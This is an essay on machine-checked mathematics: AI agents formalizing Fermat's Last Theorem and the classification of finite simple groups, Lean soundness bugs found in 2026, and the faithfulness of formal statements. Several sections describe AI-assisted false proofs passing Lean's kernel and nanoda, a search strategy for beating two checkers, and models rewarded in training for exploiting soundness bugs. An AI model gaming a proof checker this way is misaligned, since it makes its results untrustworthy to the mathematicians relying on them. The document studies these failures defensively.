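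Computer scientists did most of this work, and they chose deep theorems about elementary objects such as graphs, whole numbers and spheres. Many research mathematicians study far more elaborate objects. When Buzzard and some undergraduates formalized schemes, a basic notion in modern algebraic geometry, he was shocked to find that nobody had done so in any proof assistant. A geometer who tried one of these systems would first have had to formalize most of geometry.

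### What changed

Lean's developers decided in 2017 to move its mathematics into a separate library, Mathlib, which then held little more than the rational numbers and definitions of groups, rings and topological spaces. Mathlib has a single definition of each concept, so one contributor's theorem about groups works immediately with another's theorem about real numbers. Large projects often spend much of their time on background material, which a shared library makes available to everyone else. By October 2026, according to Hales, Mathlib contained nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors.

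Buzzard, Commelin and the topologist Patrick Massot helped draw mathematicians to proof assistants with a project that Buzzard admits was partly a public relations stunt. They spent eight months writing 16,000 lines of code to define perfectoid spaces, the objects for which Scholze was widely expected to win his Fields Medal. Mathematicians noticed the project, even though the only perfectoid space it constructed was the empty one.

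*Blueprints* let people who had never met divide the work. A blueprint explains a proof in ordinary language, splits it into small lemmas, and maps which lemmas depend on which. A volunteer picks a lemma and proves it in Lean, assuming the lemmas it depends on. Because the kernel checks the result, the organizers don't need to know the volunteer or read the proof. Massot wrote a blueprint for Scholze's theorem. The Simons Foundation describes another for the prime number theorem, which software engineers had been working through on weekends. In 2025, workshop participants finished it in five full days.

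Prominent users helped proof assistants win acceptance. In late 2023, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, used a blueprint to formalize a new theorem he had proved with three colleagues, and volunteers finished the work in about three weeks. At that speed, an author could hope to have a formal proof before the referees reported.

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, gave mathematicians a reason to want formal proofs by describing errors in his own papers. While lecturing on one of them in 1999–2000, years after he had written it, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma as stated could not be saved, though he managed to replace it with a weaker one. Carlos Simpson had argued in 1998 that the main result of another paper, by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov, could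 not be true, but Voevodsky continued to believe the result until 2013.

Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen later found something similar about reputation and refereeing in interviews with journal editors. Voevodsky started using Rocq and began to design new foundations for mathematics that would suit proof assistants.

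Buzzard had a similar experience. In a blog post excerpted in skybrian-links' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he traces his interest in Lean to a midlife crisis in which he realised he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

People wrote nearly all of these formal proofs. In 2026 AI systems took over the largest projects. They read a paper or book and write the formal proof, a process mathematicians call *autoformalization*.

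Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. In 2024 Buzzard launched a community project to formalize the theorem. The blueprint for the initial phase alone ran to 86 pages, and everyone expected the work to take years.

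In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They worked from a shared map of statements, much like the blueprints that volunteers use in human formalization projects. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

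The agents' log, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes several false statements that agents caught, but these were the agents' own mistakes, not errors in the published proof. On the last day, for example, one agent admitted approving a false lemma that another had refuted by computing a case the first had only argued about.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir". Buzzard, who held a five-year grant to do the same work, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He had made the same judgment about the odd order theorem. Mathematicians already believed Wiles, so a formal proof could remove little doubt.

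### The classification of finite simple groups

There was more room for doubt about the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though according to Scientific American some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. The mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a gap, which took 1,221 pages to fill in 2004. In *Big mathematics*, the historian Volker Remmert and the mathematician Rebecca Waldecker see the classification as an excellent opportunity to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

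In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one user thought that getting humans to formalize the proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be hopeless because it is so long, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Less than two years later, a team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick built an AI system for this purpose, described in *FormaTheoria* (2026). In about seven months, the system formalized four theorems on the way to the classification, including the odd order theorem, which had taken Gonthier's team six years. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 韩 (2026) reported on September 3 that a member of the team still saw an enormous distance to the full classification.

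The start-up Axiom Math released a Lean formalization of the full classification of finite simple groups on October 26. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization follows the original proof, so it tested the argument mathematicians had been relying on.

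Most of the errors it exposed were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. But Axiom also found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that needed resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a 1986 proof by John Walter depended on the claim that a certain family of groups is closed, so that the argument never leads outside it. That claim fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom and two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, repaired the proof by proving a new theorem. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though its published proof was wrong.

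Mathematicians who relied on the classification were therefore right about the theorem, but for 40 years the published argument contained a false step. This arguably reflects well on expert judgment, since there was roughly one noteworthy departure for every 440 pages and none of them invalidated the theorem. But nobody could have known this without checking all 15,000 pages, which people had not managed to do.

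The size of these AI-written proofs is a poor guide to how much mathematics they contain. Earlier in 2026, Math Inc. had an AI system formalize the best packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. Hales reports that the proof began at about 500,000 lines and that pruning cut it to about 200,000. Anthropic concedes that its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so other people can't build on it as easily as on the older projects. In November, Axiom tried to avoid this problem with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it designed as a library for others to use.

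### The dissenters

William Farmer, a computer scientist at McMaster University, supports formal mathematics but thinks that proof assistants put certification before communication. He argues in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) that most people who use mathematics care more about conveying ideas than about certifying them, and have little reason to spend months learning an unfamiliar logic. He proposes writing definitions and theorems in a formal language while allowing proofs to stay in ordinary prose.

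Buzzard supports the complaint about communication with an example from 2020, when Mario Carneiro used software to translate the Metamath proof of the prime number theorem into Lean. The output was tens of thousands of lines without comments, from which a human reader could learn only that the theorem was true.

AI has changed the balance of Farmer's argument. Proof assistants are much more accessible now that mathematicians can get a Lean proof without learning Lean. Communication has probably become worse, since nobody is going to read 43 million lines for the ideas. Farmer's alternative would make a theorem's claim clearer, but it would not have helped Scholze, who needed the proof checked.

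The number theorist Michael Harris, who writes the newsletter *Silicon Reckoner*, thinks mathematicians want understanding much more than certainty. He also worries that the technology companies behind these tools will come to shape what mathematics is for.

Harris's argument is strong for theorems like Fermat's, where a certificate added little to what people already believed. It is weaker for Scholze and Voevodsky, who wanted certainty about results on which they and others were building. The Liquid Tensor Experiment also gave Scholze some understanding, but only because people did the formalizing and had to grasp each step before writing it down. When AI agents do the formalizing, no person has to understand any of it, and much of that benefit may disappear. Anthropic itself doesn't think a formal proof should replace an exposition that humans can understand.

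### What acceptance consists of

Few people who accept machine-checked proofs use a proof assistant themselves. Farmer knows of no study that has counted users, but he estimates that there are fewer than 300,000 among more than 30 million mathematicians, computing professionals, engineers and scientists, which is at most 1% and probably far less. Most of those people aren't research mathematicians, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in mathematics departments. The evidence for acceptance comes mainly from what prominent mathematicians and some journals do.

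Few people now dispute that proof assistants can handle serious mathematics. *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a web page that tracks a well-known list of theorems, now lists 100% of them as formalized. Mathematicians also seem willing to treat a formal proof as settling whether a theorem is correct, as Scholze did, but journals ask for more. Peer-reviewed journals accepted papers in which human mathematicians had paired machine-checked proofs by Axiom's system with a written explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

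The mathematician Alex Kontorovich edited a journal's special issue on proof assistants in 2023. He points out that a journal has to judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that the proof assistant Lean can't help with the second judgment, because it will also certify trivial statements such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

Even on correctness, Buzzard does not accept "checked in Lean" without further work. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, describes what happened when Anthropic asked him to look at the Fermat proof. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and tried to compile it, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes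 of memory, where the proof compiled.

Buzzard is more careful about the classification of finite simple groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and he has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that the definitions of those groups are right. He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left out the Monster, for example, the statement would have been false and impossible to prove.

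## Why people trust the proof checker, and how it has failed

Buzzard believes the formal statement of the classification mainly because Axiom's system proved it. That is a good reason only if Lean doesn't accept proofs of false statements, and in the summer of 2026 people got Lean to accept such proofs several times. A fault that makes this possible is called a *soundness bug*. A single soundness bug can be enough to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

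### How a proof reaches the kernel

A person or AI proving a theorem in Lean usually writes a short script. A part of Lean called the *elaborator* runs the script and works out the full formal proof, including the steps the script leaves out. The kernel then checks every step against the rules of the logic, so nobody has to trust the elaborator, which users can even extend with their own code. Lean can also write the proof to a file so that an *independent checker*, a program written by someone else, can check it again. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

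Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It runs the author's code in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, and extracts only the proof, as data that can't run. It then compares the result with a trusted file containing the theorem the user asked for.

The idea of a separate check goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the 1960s. *De Bruijn's criterion* is that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, simple program can check. A sceptic can then read that program or write another one.

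Even a very small checker can go wrong. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a text that accompanies a teaching system called Peano Lab, gives an example. Suppose x in the statement "every number y equals x" is replaced with a particular number that is also called y. The result should mean that every number equals that particular number, which is false. A program that simply writes y in place of x produces "every number y equals y", which is true. A checker with this fault could accept a proof of the trivial statement as a proof of the false one.

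Robin Milner protected the kernel in a different way in his 1970s system, Edinburgh LCF. In LCF, a theorem is a special kind of value that only the functions that carry out the rules of logic can create. One such function takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write any program to combine these functions, but the programming language prevents them from making a theorem in any other way.

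An LCF system can throw the proof away once it has the theorem. This was an important practical gain, according to the preface to the 1979 book on LCF, because large proofs tended to clog up the computer's working space (quoted by Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, 2012). Isabelle and HOL Light follow Milner's design. Lean and Rocq keep the proof, which makes it easy to hand to another checker.

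In his 1998 essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Robert Pollack asked what a reader gains from machine checking. His example was a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had at the time. Pollack thought a simple checker, which a doubtful reader could write, would be enough to check the derivation, but a person would still have to understand what the theorem means.

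### The summer of 2026

Until recently, people who wrote formal proofs had little reason to attack the checker. In December 2025, Jason Rute warned in a Lean community discussion that an AI system might exploit quirks of Lean, perhaps even a true soundness bug, to make a bad proof look believable. He thought this had been rare so far. By March 2026, people were using an AI model to search for soundness bugs in both Rocq and Lean.

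On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was not very alarming. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it did not affect Comparator, and an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways of cheating already existed.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the question for almost a century. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof that the conjecture is false, and so did a week-old version of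 nanoda.

Two unrelated bugs were responsible, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel skipped a check when handling one kind of data-type definition. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both omissions. Nanoda's bug was already public, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. After the incident, the Lean project advised using the latest version of both checkers.

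More bugs followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. Lean's August 10 release lists 12 kernel changes, including the July fixes. Five fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and most of the rest added precautions. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof pass Comparator unless the user also ran an independent checker such as nanoda.

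The Lean release of August 21 fixed three more, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. In one case nanoda also accepted the false proof, and this time the two programs seem to have shared the mistake. Another was a memory fault in the software the kernel runs on, which an attacker could exploit only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. That makes eight definite soundness bugs fixed in a month, and false proofs based on two of them had passed both checkers. According to the Lean notes for September 14, the last three needed a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust.

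### One in 100 million

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000. (The figure is only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.) If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept the same faulty proof is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. In general, the second factor should be the chance that the second checker fails *given that the first has failed*. If the second accepts half of the faulty proofs that get past the first, the combined chance is 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one in 20,000, so the second checker only halves the risk. Checkers tend to fail together when their programmers copy a design or misread the same difficult rule.

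Two checkers offer much less protection than the calculation implies when a capable prover is looking for flaws, even if the checkers have no mistake in common. Both checkers are public, so the prover can run them and see which one rejects an attempt. Suppose it makes random attempts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a way past a given checker. It will need about 10,000 attempts to find a way past the first and another 10,000 for the second. If it can then combine the two tricks in one proof, it will have beaten both checkers after about 20,000 attempts, rather than the 100 million that multiplying the odds gives. Ten thousand agents, the number OpenAI put to work on Navier–Stokes, would need about two attempts each.

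If the checkers failed independently, each extra one would multiply the attacker's work by 10,000, but here it adds only 10,000 attempts. The model is crude, because some tricks won't combine and a good prover would read the source code instead of guessing. But the false Collatz disproof did combine two unrelated flaws in this way.

The product is still a reasonable guide when a proof contains an honest mistake, as long as the checkers really are different, but not when the author gains from passing the check and can search for ways to pass it. AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model that finds a soundness bug by chance during training is rewarded for it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post signed Max and Thomas, adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI searched for all the bugs it reported or came across some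 of them because a model was cheating.

### A spare car on a trailer

Paulson thinks Lean's design is partly to blame. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), he compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare won't start either. He had argued in *Why not just use Lean?* (April 2026) that Milner's design makes stored proofs unnecessary.

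Paulson's main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. The Collatz bug was in the code for *inductive types*, which define data such as lists and trees by saying how to build them up. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for these types, while Isabelle and the HOL systems construct them outside the kernel from a few basic principles. Paulson compares that work to breaking rocks, but a mistake in it can't produce a false theorem because the kernel still checks every step. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

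Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs Selsam's search had found by then. These came from a deliberate bug hunt, so Paulson may still be right about errors that nobody was looking for. But anyone who had run nanoda would have been safe from those particular bugs.

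De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. He rejects a suggestion that Lean restrict the programming features that made the attack possible. An attacker could bypass those features by writing the proof file directly, so the kernel must be able to reject bad input by itself, in its own process.

Paulson has the better argument about the size of the kernel, and de Moura has partly accepted it, since one of his colleagues is now working on simpler kernels for Lean. De Moura's case for keeping the proof is stronger when the proof comes from an AI system or a stranger, because a user can check the saved proof as plain data on a different machine, with a program the author had no part in, without running the author's code next to the kernel.

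Hales's guest post on Terence Tao's blog, published on October 9, gives mathematicians guidance on Lean's reliability. Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science, and he begins with Lean's logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves leads to a contradiction. Lean's logic belongs to a family called type theory, in which trying to define such a set is a syntax error. Hales also cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated standard set theory into a logic of this kind, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. This gives some reassurance about the rules, but none about the program that applies them. De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake and did not affect the logic.

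Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, attributes to both Hales and Tao a broader worry that as AI systems write and check proofs on a large scale, people may lose the ability to judge for themselves whether the whole chain of verification deserves trust.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A checker is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a verified version of HOL Light, and Paulson calls it the ultimate choice for soundness. In Lean4Lean, Mario Carneiro is formalizing Lean's logic and proving that a kernel implements it. In July, his proof did not yet cover inductive types. The checker's code for them copied the official kernel's design, so it had the same bug. De Moura says Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to finish the proof.

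In October Lean's developers released con-leche, the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The proof shows that for any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, set theory contains a structure in which all of them hold. No structure can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. The search strategy from the previous calculation fails against such a kernel because it has no such mistake to find.

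An attacker would have to find a flaw beneath the kernel, in the compiler that turned Con-leche into machine instructions or in the software that runs them. To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate Con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler fault that affects one version is very unlikely to affect the other.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the company Trail of Bits, describes a problem below the kernel. The company's researchers were using GPT-5.6 to review code when they found a text operation for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. They used the mismatch to write a few lines that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an optional shortcut that relies on compiled code. Lean's command for listing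 axioms showed the shortcut as an extra axiom.

The official Lean kernel checked Con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. Running other checkers on the proof makes that less likely, but they could have bugs too. The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so proving that assumption would require another assumption at least as open to doubt.

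For these reasons no chain of checkers ends in certainty. DeMillo and Lipton treat this regress as an argument against automated proof. Their 2026 paper opens with an exchange from the philosopher Imre Lakatos in which one character asks how we know that proof checking is always accurate. The other replies that we know nothing for certain and that wanting certainty leads people to boring problems. The reply is more useful than the objection, because the remaining worries about con-leche are about compilers, hardware and the consistency of set theory, and everyone who does mathematics with a computer already depends on the first two.

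### What happened to trust

Lean's developers fixed the bugs quickly and were open about what had gone wrong. Three days passed before anyone reported the bug behind Kumar's proof, but the developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. They took about three hours to merge a fix for the memory fault that Trail of Bits found, and five days to resolve the remaining disagreement. De Moura published postmortems on August 1 and August 24, and the release notes specify which bugs could get past the recommended checks. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

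No accepted theorem seems to have been withdrawn because of these bugs. OpenAI did retract three of its 722 manuscripts, but because of a sign error, and Xena notes that those three had no Lean code. There is also good evidence that the bugs did not affect Mathlib, Lean's main library. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so Mathlib's theorems don't depend on any mistake in the official kernel.

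Proofs that AI systems wrote and nobody has read most need several checkers, but the largest of them are also the hardest to recheck. Anthropic's Fermat proof has 13 million lines, another project has more than 50 million, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of this size.

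After this episode, people should be about as confident as before in a theorem that mathematicians formalized by hand, but less confident in an AI-written proof when all they know is that Lean accepted it. Buzzard takes roughly this view. He noted on Xena in November that nobody had yet systematically run the tests he recommends on OpenAI's manuscripts.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, still believes results that Lean has verified. But in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Hardwig would say Friedman can be justified in deferring to Lean anyway, as long as he has good reasons to think it reliable. Fast repairs and public postmortems are such reasons, but an outsider who has never heard of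 nanoda doesn't have them.

Kumar's proof was easy to distrust because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have been major news, and according to Max, anyone who reviewed it could find the trick. A false proof of something plausible might go undetected for longer. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year of their post, a false AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator, get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take at least 48 hours to expose. Max expects this to happen because training rewards cheating and models are improving quickly. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code professionally, expects the community to catch any such proof sooner. Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to show up under another kind of inspection. For instance, the elaborator rejects the faulty definition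 from the Collatz proof when it is written as ordinary Lean code.

A flawed proof would also count for Max if the checkers worked perfectly but the theorem was subtly misstated. Thomas admits he has paid less attention to this possibility. In December, Karazoupis submitted a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about sums of two primes (*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement he had actually written was true and easy to prove.

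## Who checks that the formal statement says what was meant

A *faithful statement* is a formal statement that means what the people relying on it take it to mean. Kernels don't test for this, so more kernel checks would not have exposed Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. To check that a statement is faithful, someone has to read it and every definition it uses. The problem became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI released machine-checked proofs about many well-known open questions at once.

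### Why a program can't settle the question

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that no mechanical check can prove a statement faithful. Let Q be a question in ordinary mathematical language and S a Lean statement of it. A program can prove something about how S relates to Q only if both are formal, so someone must first write a formal version of Q, called S′. The program may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this leaves the same problem of whether S′ is faithful to Q. Somebody eventually has to read a formal statement and judge that it expresses the question. They take the idea from the philosopher James Fetzer, who applied it to programs and physical machines in 1988.

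A proof that S and S′ are equivalent is still useful if different people wrote them, because an error would go unnoticed only if both people had made the same mistake.

The argument shows that nobody can *prove* a statement faithful. It doesn't support Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion that only humans can judge whether it is. A language model can compare a question in English with a statement in Lean and judge whether they match. Its judgment may well be good, but it is fallible, like a referee's. DeDeo and Duede (2026) seem closer to the truth in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, where they argue that evidence for a match between formal and informal mathematics can accumulate without ever becoming deductive certainty.

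### How statements go wrong

Changing the order of two quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", can change a theorem. Kallel and El Louadi's example comes from Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, with its limit of π/√18 (about 74.05%) on the density of a sphere packing. Inside a finite ball of radius r a packing can do slightly better because of what happens at the edge, so the bound needs an error term c/r. In 2017 Scharf pointed out a detail in the book that Hales had written as a blueprint for the formal proof. These two statements differ:

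- For every packing there is a number c such that the density in a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r.
- There is a number c such that, for every packing, the density in a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r.

The statement in Hales's book allows c to depend on the packing by mistake, while the intended theorem has one c for all packings. With a single c, no packing fills more than 75% of a ball whose radius exceeds about 105 times c. If each packing has its own c, there may be no radius that works for all of them. The Kepler conjecture follows either way, because c/r goes to zero as the ball grows. But a kernel would accept a correct proof of either statement.

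A definition can also be empty. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt in Isabelle to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a law about pairs of primes. No number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the theorem held for all primes because there weren't any, just as an empty list counts as sorted.

The usual check is to test definitions on cases with known answers, for example by proving that 7 is prime and 9 is not. DeDeo and Duede quote a leader of the project that formalized sphere packing, who says this catches most bugs, but "sometimes things don't get caught till you try something very bizarre or very deep."

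*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, describes a more aggressive test. Its authors had an AI agent attack their Lean code for several hours. The agent tried to prove the conjecture in dimension 60, the next case, which they believed was out of reach. It also looked for counterexamples to the published results that the code used without proof. Success at either would have exposed a bad definition or a false assumption. The authors then proved those published results in Lean one by one, so they were no longer assumptions. A failed attack is good evidence, though not proof, that a formal statement is faithful, and a machine can produce this evidence.

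### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Carefully rescaled grids do better than any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly, and mathematicians expected no arrangement to do much better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found much better arrangements. They have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

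*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, contains a "digested, human-verified version" of the argument, with reflections on it and on the earlier mathematics it draws on. One of the paper's nine authors, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, indicated that he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

They were so quick partly because OpenAI had shown the argument to mathematicians before announcing it, as Buzzard mentions in his account of these months. People already believed the result by the time there was a complete Lean proof, which Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced with a newer model on June 26.

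### Connes's conjecture

On August 1 OpenAI released ten more results, and this time every one had a Lean proof from the start. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalized them.

One result disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, called its *group von Neumann algebra*, but the algebra can lose information about the group. Take the numbers 0 to 3 in binary: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding them with carrying gives 01 + 01 = 10, and any carry off the left end is dropped. Adding them without carrying gives 01 + 01 = 00. The two kinds of addition make different groups, because every number added to itself gives 00 without carrying but not with it. Yet both groups have the same algebra, which amounts to four independent complex numbers, so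 you can't tell from the algebra which addition it came from.

Connes conjectured that this can't happen to groups that have *property (T)* and are *ICC*. Property (T) is a kind of rigidity in how a group can act on certain spaces. ICC stands for infinite conjugacy classes. The conjugacy class of an element g is the set of all hgh⁻¹ for h in the group, and ICC requires this set to be infinite for every g except the identity. A non-identity element that commutes with everything violates the condition, because hgh⁻¹ is then always g.

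*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains that OpenAI's counterexample uses an infinite version of the carrying trick. The counterexample gives infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra.

Within a day, J. L. Nielsen called the disproof invalid in a posted paper. 梦晨 (2026) reported in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* that Nielsen had traced through the 37,000 lines of published Lean code and concluded that one of the groups satisfied neither condition. Nielsen argued that the lemmas about ICC applied to a transformed object, not to the original group, which has elements that commute with everything. Nielsen also wrote Lean proofs of these objections.

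The argument then moved from the mathematics to the critic. Kallel and El Louadi recount that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the paper, that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and that the author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. The text looked machine-generated. Some people decided which side was right by asking language models.

梦晨's article lists three things that could have gone wrong if Nielsen was right:

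- The proof covers only part of the group. The kernel excludes this, unless it has a soundness bug. OpenAI's formal theorem includes ICC as an explicit condition, with a definition that Kallel and El Louadi call standard, and the kernel would have rejected a proof that left some elements out.
- The group in the code isn't the one in the manuscript. The manuscript would then need correcting, but the conjecture would still be false, because any groups that meet the conditions and share an algebra refute it.
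- The code defines property (T) wrongly. Only a faulty definition, of property (T) or of another term in the statement, could have saved the conjecture.

The useful question was whether the definitions were right, so Nielsen's long trace through the proof was mostly misdirected. Kallel and El Louadi make a related mistake when they write that nobody could resolve the dispute by reading the formal statement alone. When the claim is that certain groups exist, a faithful formal statement and a sound kernel are enough to establish it, however the proof constructs the groups.

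An expert does need to check whether one definition leaves anything out. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only spaces on the same level as the group. This restriction appears harmless here because the groups are countable, so any counterexample on a higher level would contain a smaller one that the definition already covers.

### Where the dispute stands

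Connes's conjecture is false, and showing this no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. Zhou, working separately with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had assembled a preliminary manuscript with a different counterexample by July 27. This counterexample keeps the ingredients of the two groups fixed and changes only how one part acts on the other. Zhou checked the argument, used Lean for selected parts, and thanks a colleague for reading the manuscript carefully. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, lists a conditional formalization, which still assumes some results. Nobody seems to have published a challenge to Zhou's proof.

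OpenAI's theorem is stronger, since Zhou gives one pair of groups and OpenAI gives an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 chapter reports and found only one review of the Connes chapter. That review was favourable and reported no substantive error, but nobody had independently reproduced the infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki organized the review project themselves and disclose that they used AI in writing the audit. The reference site MathWorld also accepts the stronger result. Its entry by Weisstein, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, credits OpenAI with the disproof and says the infinite family answers a further question that Sorin Popa asked in 2013.

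The critique kept circulating after the reasons for taking it seriously were gone. On September 13, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a mathematicians' social network, was still sharing Nielsen's abstract, which ends, "The conjecture remains open."

### Measuring the August release

Kallel and El Louadi downloaded the August files and measured how much a human would have to read. OpenAI had put the theorem statements in separate files from the proofs. The proofs came to about 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The Connes statement is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

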